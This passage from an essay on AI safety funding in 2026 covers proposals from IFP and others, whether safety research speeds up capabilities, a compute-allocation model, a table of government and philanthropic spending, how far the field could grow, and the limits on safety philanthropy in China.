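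Supporters of such plans can answer the objection about sabotage. A country has little reason to attack a foreign laboratory for learning how to keep AI under control, particularly if the laboratory publishes its findings. Vaccines and tests for new diseases protect the rival's citizens too. The answer is less convincing for Hammond's data centres. From a satellite, a guarded site full of chips and leading AI researchers would look exactly like the Project, and a nervous rival would assume that it was. A safety programme of that kind would have to let foreign inspectors in, which would make it harder to keep the secrets the site is designed to protect.

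The Institute for Progress (IFP), a research group in Washington, makes a less dramatic proposal in its essay *Preparing for Launch*. Its central idea is that the order of inventions matters. The same AI ability can help either a thief or a bank find a flaw in the bank's software, so IFP argues that the government should pay for the defensive use to arrive first. The proposal is based partly on Warp Speed, in which the state guaranteed purchases and cut delays while companies developed the vaccines. The first vaccine to win full approval took nine months instead of the usual decade.

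The essay also warns against spending too early. When IFP wrote it, proving that all the software in critical infrastructure was secure would have been ruinously expensive, but AI might suddenly make it cheap. The sensible course was to measure progress and, while waiting, fix the slow purchasing rules that would keep new software out of government systems. The autumn's machine-checked proofs and an emergency in October suggest that the wait may be nearly over. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that governments and companies around the world shut down websites on 22 October because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

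Defences against disease take longer to put in place than cyber defences, which can be deployed as quickly as software. IFP thinks an attacker with a new virus may have the advantage, because lamps that disinfect air and adaptable vaccines take years to install or prepare. It therefore accepts some restrictions in biology, such as requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check orders and customers. It is much less willing to hold back AI in general. It cites a list of medical technologies, including better vaccines for malaria and tuberculosis, that would together save about 3.6 million lives a year, and it thinks AI could bring them sooner.

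### Does safety work speed up AI?

Spending on AI safety could be counterproductive if it made AI more capable sooner. This has probably happened at least once. Researchers worried about safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they prefer. The technique made models better behaved, but it also turned them into useful chatbots, and ChatGPT's success set off much of the investment that now worries those researchers.

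The harm from such a spillover depends on how much sooner the danger comes. In the earlier example, dangerous AI was four years away, and 5,000 researchers would finish only 20,000 of the 30,000 person-years of safety work needed by then. Another 2,500 people would finish the rest. If the larger group's discoveries brought the danger forward by a year, it would still complete 22,500 person-years, more than the original 5,000 researchers would have. The extra people would do net harm only if they brought the danger forward by more than 16 months. That would be a large effect for 2,500 people to have when investors are already putting hundreds of billions of dollars into the same goal. But a single discovery as useful as human feedback might have that effect, so funders should ask of each project whether a company would pay for it anyway.

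The question also applies to computing power, because safety experiments use chips that could be doing something else. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power among making AI more capable, making it safe, and serving customers. The company can take chips for extra safety work from either of the other two uses. Taking them from capability research delays stronger AI, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. Using chips that would have served customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive.

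In Gan's main case, safety work paid for by customers and done early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance is 25% to begin with, it falls to 14%. These starting figures are assumptions. The two results are closer than they look, because in models of this type the chance of getting through safely is

chance of survival = e^(−total hazard).

Safety work roughly halves the total hazard in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second. That halving depends on Gan's assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody has measured. The more useful result is that cutting capability research as well improved the outcome by less than one percentage point. If that is right, a government could get most of the benefit without slowing development, by requiring companies to set aside some of the computing power they now sell.

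The model also gives some support to early commitments. Under the simple rules Gan tested, a company loses little by committing to a fixed safety share before it knows how well the research will work, unless safety work also makes AI more capable.

### What people spend now

Nobody officially tracks global spending on AI safety. IFP estimated that technical safety research received roughly $100 million a year in 2025 and made up about 2% of AI papers. One charitable funder, Coefficient Giving, has since committed several times that amount. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The funder committed another $352 million in August 2026 alone and expects to pass $1 billion for the year.

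Coefficient Giving's figure includes computer security, training and recruitment, which IFP's probably leaves out. The billion also includes the full value of multi-year grants, such as $68 million to Epoch AI over three years and more than $70 million to Redwood Research over two. Epoch and Redwood supply much of the independent evidence about what AI can do and what went wrong in July, so the public relies on one charity's funding for a good deal of what it knows about both.

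Governments now spend less than they did on wartime programmes. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the yearly budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests the strongest models, at about £66 million. The equivalent American agency gets $10 million. Relative to the size of its economy, Britain spends about 70 times as much on this work as the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are.

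Britain announced more in October, after the summer's incidents had added to worries about AI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £120 million for the institute, £165 million for defence against biological threats and £130 million for cyber defence. Less than a third of this £415 million for security is for AI safety research. The package also funds stronger AI by helping British AI firms, for example through £60 million for a fund that invests in them. OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the new biosecurity laboratory free use of their models worth up to £200 million at list price, which costs the companies less than that to provide.

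| Source of money | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI | Over $1 billion | Commitments expected in 2026 | Safety research, security, training |
| Coefficient Giving, biology | Over $150 million | 2026 so far | Defence against disease |
| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion | Planned for 2026 | All its causes, including medicine |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million | Each year | Testing and research |
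| The same institute | £120 million | Announced October 2026 | Testing and research |
| UK biological and cyber defence | £295 million | Announced October 2026 | Resilience |
| US testing agency | $10 million | Each year | Testing |
| Genesis Mission | Over $5 billion | Pledged July 2026 | Using AI in science |
| Investors worldwide | $769 billion | Estimate for 2026 | Building and running stronger AI |

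The OpenAI Foundation's figure comes from The Next Web (2026). Only part of it is for AI safety, so adding all of it to the other figures would overstate the total.

The largest gap in these accounts is the AI companies' own safety work. The companies rarely publish what they spend on it, and it would be hard to agree on what to count. For example, protecting a model from theft is safety work, but also protects the company's property. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made a rough count in March and thought the people focused on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. If that means 300 people, each costing $2 million a year including computing power, the companies spend $600 million a year, less than 0.1% of what investors are putting into AI. OpenAI has since moved staff to safety, so the number is probably higher now.

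Known funding for AI safety in 2026, excluding work by companies, is probably between $1 billion and $2 billion, including a few hundred million from smaller charitable funders. Lee's comparison is therefore out of date, as the American military budget is now several hundred times larger, not 8,000 times. Under the earlier rule for proportional funding, with an elasticity of 0.1, present spending is the recommended amount if AI has a 0.01% chance of killing everyone in the next 20 years. The rule recommends ten times as much at a risk of 0.1%, and 100 times as much at 1%.

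### How much more the field could use

Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its work, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It has responded by making bigger grants, including $160 million for a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and by paying for more computing power and higher salaries. It also looks for people, especially at AI companies, who could start new organisations. A funder in this position can spend more, but it is harder to say how much extra research this would produce, since some of the money will only raise salaries.

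If 5,000 people work in the field and each costs $300,000 a year, including computing power, the total is $1.5 billion, close to present spending. At the same cost per person, spending $17 billion a year would take about 57,000 people, and spending $170 billion would take about 570,000, more than worked on Apollo at its peak. If the field doubled every year, which would be very fast for work that needs years of training, it would reach 57,000 people in three and a half years and 570,000 in nearly seven. Automated researchers could reduce the number of people needed. If each person supervised $3 million worth of computing power a year, 57,000 people could spend $170 billion.

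These sums are for research. A government that wanted to spend tens of billions of dollars soon could spend them on vaccine factories, air filters and software repairs, because these draw on much larger industries.

Slow public funding is an easier limit to remove. IFP reports that American scientists wait up to 20 months for a grant. At the pace of METR's newest tests, AI's time horizon would grow nearly fiftyfold in that time. Coefficient Giving recently took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs approval from only the main investigator and one other person. Taxpayers would expect more checks than that, but those checks needn't take 20 months.

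Much more charitable money may be coming. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the IPO price. If they gave away 5% of that each year and a third of it went to AI safety, the field would get about $1.9 billion a year, roughly doubling its present funding. But the founders may prefer other causes, such as global health, and many employees who also plan to give can't sell most of their shares until the spring. Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches donors with scientific projects, warns that it is hard to give away such sums well.

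Safety funding that comes from Anthropic's shares also depends on the AI development it is supposed to make safe. A long pause in that development would lower the value of the shares and shrink the safety budgets that depended on them, just when researchers most needed money to make use of the pause. A charity funded by those shares might also find it hard to call for a pause. Taxes don't have this problem to the same degree, and a government can do things that a donor can't, such as demand a company's records or stockpile vaccines for a whole country.

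Hardly any of the new money reaches China. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent safety work there has almost no funding, although the country has 539 billionaires. Charities must register, accept government supervision and work under Communist Party leadership, which makes it difficult for even willing donors to support an independent organisation. Many able graduates who care about the risk end up in other jobs. For now the Chinese government has to lead on safety, so Western funders may do the most good by publishing methods that Chinese companies can use for free.
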